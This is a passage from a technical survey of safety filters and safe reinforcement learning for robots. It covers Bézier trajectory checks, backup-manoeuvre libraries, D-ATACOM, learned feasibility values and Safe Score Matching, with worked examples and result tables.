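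The horizon was 67 steps, or 6.7 seconds if each step lasted a tenth of a second, as in the obstacle test. That is just longer than the 6.67 seconds a vehicle needs to stop from full speed. The test did not include road users outside the filter's control. It had no collisions in 100 cases, which rules out only collision rates above about 3%.

### Policies that output the whole trajectory

A policy can also supply the entire plan itself, by outputting the parameters of a curve for the whole motion instead of issuing 50 commands a second. A program checks the curve before the robot starts to move.

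With some families of curves, a method can check the entire motion instead of only sampled moments. For example, a cubic Bézier curve has four control values $P_0, \dots, P_3$ and always stays between the smallest and largest of them. Its speed is also a Bézier curve, with control values $3(P_{i+1} - P_i)/T$ for a motion of $T$ seconds. Suppose a joint moves from 0 to 0.6 radians in one second, with control values 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. The control values of its speed are 0, 1.8 and 0, so the joint's speed never exceeds 1.8 rad/s.

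This bound is conservative, because the true peak is 0.9 rad/s. If the speed limit were 1 rad/s, the check would reject a permitted motion. Splitting the speed curve in the middle gives control values of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 for the first half and 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for the second. All of these are below 1, which proves that the motion respects the limit.

If the curve passes every check and ends at rest, the robot has a trajectory-level guarantee for the motion and the time after it, as long as the robot tracks the curve exactly and the surroundings don't change. Exploration is also smoother, because the learning algorithm varies the curve once per motion instead of disturbing every command. However, the robot can respond to an unexpected event only if the program replans during the motion.

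Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024) combined this kind of planning with reinforcement learning in *Bridging the Gap between Learning-to-Plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and tested it on tasks including hitting a puck in air hockey. They trained their network to keep constraint violations small. This makes violations less likely, but a guarantee would still require checking each curve.

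In another method, the learned component chooses a goal, such as where and how fast the mallet should meet the puck, and a trajectory optimiser calculates a joint motion that reaches it within the constraints. If the optimiser finds no solution, the robot can keep its previous plan. The motion can still violate the constraints if the arm does not behave like the optimiser's model. This may explain some of the penalty points that AiRLIHockey received in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, where it used optimal control.

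### Choosing among many escape manoeuvres

A single backup manoeuvre may become useless when the surroundings change. For example, braking protects a car on a dry road but not on ice. Kim and colleagues therefore simulate, at every step, a library of manoeuvres such as stopping, swerving or driving into a side room.

For each manoeuvre $\pi$, the filter calculates $H_\pi(s)$, the smallest safety margin over the next $T$ seconds if the robot follows $\pi$ from state $s$. It treats $H_\pi$ as a barrier function and requires $\dot H_\pi \ge -\alpha H_\pi$. The robot only has to keep the manoeuvre available, not carry it out. Among the manoeuvres with a positive margin, the filter picks the one that leaves the largest set of permitted commands, then uses a quadratic program to find the command in that set nearest to the one the policy proposed.

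The guarantee depends on the type of manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues call a manoeuvre a *backup policy* if it brings the robot to a known terminal set and keeps it there. They prove recursive feasibility and safety for the whole trajectory if the library consists of backup policies whose margins are valid barriers, and the dynamics and constraints are fixed. A *fallback policy* only has to look safe for $T$ seconds. Fallback policies are much easier to write, but they show only that the robot would be safe for that time if it followed the manoeuvre exactly.

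Four simulated tests, each with 100 trials, compared the filter with a version that used the same library but picked the manoeuvre that required the smallest change to the current command. The table gives the share of failed trials for both versions and for the best filter with a single manoeuvre.

| Task | Horizon (s) | Most permitted commands | Smallest change | Best single manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
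| Robot in a hospital corridor | 7.2 | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| Car on black ice | 3.0 | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| Quadrotor in a warehouse, simplified dynamics | 4.0 | 0% | 82% | 68% |
| Quadrotor among moving spheres, full dynamics | 0.75 | 0% | 16% | 1% |

The hospital task resembles the corridor example. Stretchers that fill the corridor approach at 3.0 m/s, faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85 m/s, so the robot has to enter a side room in time. The single-manoeuvre filters could only retrace the robot's path, which cannot work against something faster, so their failures are not very informative. The second comparison is more informative because the library was the same. Always making the smallest change kept the robot on its route until it was too late to leave.

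In the warehouse, increasing the library from four escape directions to 64 also cut the failure rate from 8% to zero, but raised the computing time from 13 to 23 milliseconds per step. In the last task, however, a single manoeuvre worked nearly as well as the full library.

In hardware tests, a small wheeled robot drove among three walking people for three minutes with a three-second horizon, using motion capture to locate the people. A quadrotor also flew two courses among virtual obstacles. These tests show that the calculation is fast enough for real robots, but they are too short to measure a failure rate.

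### Fewer corrections over the whole motion

A barrier filter also makes the smallest possible correction at each step. Even when the barrier is valid and the robot stays safe, many small corrections can add up to more than one early detour. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network $W(s)$ to estimate the total of all future corrections, measured as the squared difference between the applied command $a$ and the original controller's command $a_\pi$. Their filter prefers commands that satisfy

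$$W\big(f(s,a)\big) - W(s) + \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \le \eta + \xi ,$$

where $\eta$ is a tolerance and $\xi \ge 0$ is a penalised excess. A correction is worthwhile if it lowers the estimated future total by at least as much as it costs now.

The barrier condition remains strict, and $\xi$ can be as large as necessary, so the network can never rule out the last safe command. If the barrier is valid, the guarantee covers the whole trajectory no matter how inaccurate the network is. The network's errors can only make the corrections larger than needed.

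The test used a simplified model of a quadrotor that had to pass two spherical obstacles in 90 steps of 0.15 seconds. Over 100 starting states, the average total of corrections was 200.5 for an ordinary barrier filter and 101.3 with the network, a reduction of 49.5%. A predictive filter that planned 15 steps (2.25 seconds) ahead lowered the total further, to 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3.

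All of these filters completed every run safely, so the network made the flight smoother without making it measurably safer. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. The method does not directly suit a policy that is still learning, because $W$ describes the corrections to one fixed controller.

### D-ATACOM

Günster and colleagues use a learned prediction as the safety constraint itself. Their method, Distributional ATACOM or D-ATACOM, keeps ATACOM's controller but replaces the hand-made constraint with a *feasibility value function*:

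$$V_F^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \max\{k(s_t),\, 0\}\right], \qquad s_0 = s .$$

$V_F^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted size of all future violations from state $s$ under the current policy $\pi$. It is zero only if the policy never violates the constraint from $s$ onwards. A neural network learns this value from recorded steps by fitting its prediction at $s$ to the violation at $s$ plus $\gamma$ times its prediction for the next state. The value depends on speeds as well as positions, so the engineer does not have to rewrite a position constraint for a robot controlled by acceleration commands.

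The average can hide rare disasters, so the network predicts a normal distribution of future cost, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. D-ATACOM limits the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(s) = \mu(s) + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(s) \;\le\; \delta .$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Günster and colleagues print the variance in place of $\sigma$, but the standard formula uses the standard deviation.) The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.75 for the worst 10% of outcomes, 0.80 for the worst half, and 0.20 for the worst 90%. For the cart-pole and air hockey tasks, Günster and colleagues chose an accepted risk of 0.9, which corresponds to the worst 90%, so the uncertainty barely tightened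 the limit.

The threshold $\delta$ cannot be zero, because the network's predicted mean is always positive. A fixed threshold caused problems in air hockey. When it was low, the robot explored so little that it also learned the constraint more slowly, and when it was high, violations increased. D-ATACOM therefore adjusts $\delta$ after every episode, moving it roughly towards

$$\text{predicted cost} - \text{observed cost} + \text{budget} .$$

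If the network predicts a cost of 0.5, the robot incurs 0.3 and the budget is 0.1, the threshold moves towards 0.3 to compensate for the network's overestimate. If the observed cost exceeds the prediction by more than the budget, the threshold falls towards zero and the robot barely moves. With a budget above zero, D-ATACOM therefore aims to limit total violations rather than prevent them entirely.

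Two further changes keep the learning stable. As the robot becomes safer, its memory fills with harmless steps, so a separate memory stores the unsafe ones. The learned constraint also keeps changing, so the same policy output produces different commands at different times. The network that predicts reward therefore evaluates the command sent to the robot rather than the policy's output.

#### Cart, mobile robot and air hockey

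The cart task was to move the tip of the upright pole to a point on the other side of the rail. D-ATACOM learned faster than the other safe methods and had small violations. Unconstrained soft actor-critic earned more reward but violated the constraint heavily.

D-ATACOM's policy was not completely safe either. Its budget of 40 was equivalent to the pole hanging straight down for at least 40 control steps. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, the robot stayed at its starting position balancing the pole and never went to the goal, because the policy could not meet those budgets while moving. A comparison Lagrangian method was less sensitive to the budget but enforced the constraint less strictly.

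The navigation task was similar to the earlier one with TIAGo and Fetch. The policy received the position of Fetch's moving hand but not of its other joints, so part of the danger was hidden. D-ATACOM clearly beat the other methods on both safety and performance, and it was the only one that learned to avoid collisions actively. However, it had a model of the robot's motion, which the methods based purely on trial and error lacked. Günster and colleagues attribute much of the result to this model, so the task does not isolate the benefit of the learned value.

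On the air hockey table, D-ATACOM earned less reward than two Lagrangian methods because it handled pucks near the edge poorly. Without those starting positions, its reward improved more than theirs, but their violations fell more because they had been breaking the constraints to hit the difficult pucks. With added noise and damping that the robot model did not include, D-ATACOM earned less reward but stayed about as safe, because the network had learned from the disturbed motion.

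The method cannot yet replace ATACOM on a real robot. It can only learn which states lead to unsafe ones by visiting unsafe states, which safe exploration is meant to avoid. It did not solve the air hockey task with seven joints and equality constraints, and it still needs a model of the robot. Günster and colleagues leave open how to resolve conflicts between learned and known constraints.

### Why a learned value is an estimate and not a proof

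Suppose a network estimates the value $V$ for the robot in front of the wall and can underestimate it by up to 0.03. When the robot is 0.77 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the true value is +0.02, but the network may output −0.01. A filter then accepts the state as safe, and the robot hits the wall at 0.28 m/s.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) proves that a margin solves this problem if a bound on the error is known. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action the filter evaluates, a predicted value of at most $-\varepsilon$ guarantees a true value of at most zero. In the example, the filter would require a predicted value of at most −0.03, and the robot would lose 3 cm of space.

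But the proof assumes the bound, and testing the network at many points cannot establish it, as with the learned distances to the shelf. The policy increases the risk because it searches for rewarding actions that the network permits, and may find exactly those that the network wrongly rates as safe. Li and colleagues say it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds, and their own experiments use no margin.

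Discounting can cause an error even in a perfect network. To make learning converge, programs usually replace the exact recursion with

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,k(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{k(s),\; \min_a V_\gamma\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

At 0.76 m from the wall and 1 m/s, a collision at 0.2 m/s or more is unavoidable, and the true value is +0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the exact solution of the discounted recursion is about −0.01, because the recursion gives more weight to the present distance from the wall than to the collision half a second later. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is correctly positive.

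D-ATACOM's value has another weakness, because it describes the robot's current policy. Each update changes that policy, so the old data then describe the consequences of behaviour the robot no longer shows. In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. For model-based reinforcement learning, they list guarantees that come from additions such as barrier functions and safety filters.

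### Safe Score Matching

Li and colleagues train the policy using a value learned by a network. In states the network classifies as feasible, the policy learns to choose rewarding actions from those with a predicted value of at most zero. In all other states, it learns only to minimize the worst future violation. The horizon is unlimited but discounted, and the theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

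The policy is a *diffusion model*, which refines random noise into an action in five steps. When a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, a diffusion model can represent both routes, whereas a normal distribution has a single peak and may put most of its probability between them. In one demonstration, a simulated quadrotor passed on the left in some runs and on the right in others, from nearly the same starting point.

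The program estimates the best available value at a state by comparing a small set of candidate actions. In a task where a quadrotor had to settle at a target state, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the quadrotor ended farther from its target. In another quadrotor task, where the path repeatedly approached the boundary, Safe Score Matching classified the fewest starting states as safe, and a rival method classified starting states more accurately.

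The clearest numbers come from two simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps per episode in which the robot exceeds the limit, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Constraint during training | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | expected total | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | expected total | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
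| RESPO | every state | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | every state | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Safe Score Matching | every state | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

CAL and ALGD were allowed a cost of 25, so their results partly reflect a looser target. The comparison with RAC is more informative because RAC also uses a learned reachability value and is designed to satisfy the constraint in every state. But on HalfCheetah, two of RAC's five training runs ended with policies that broke the speed limit at almost every step.
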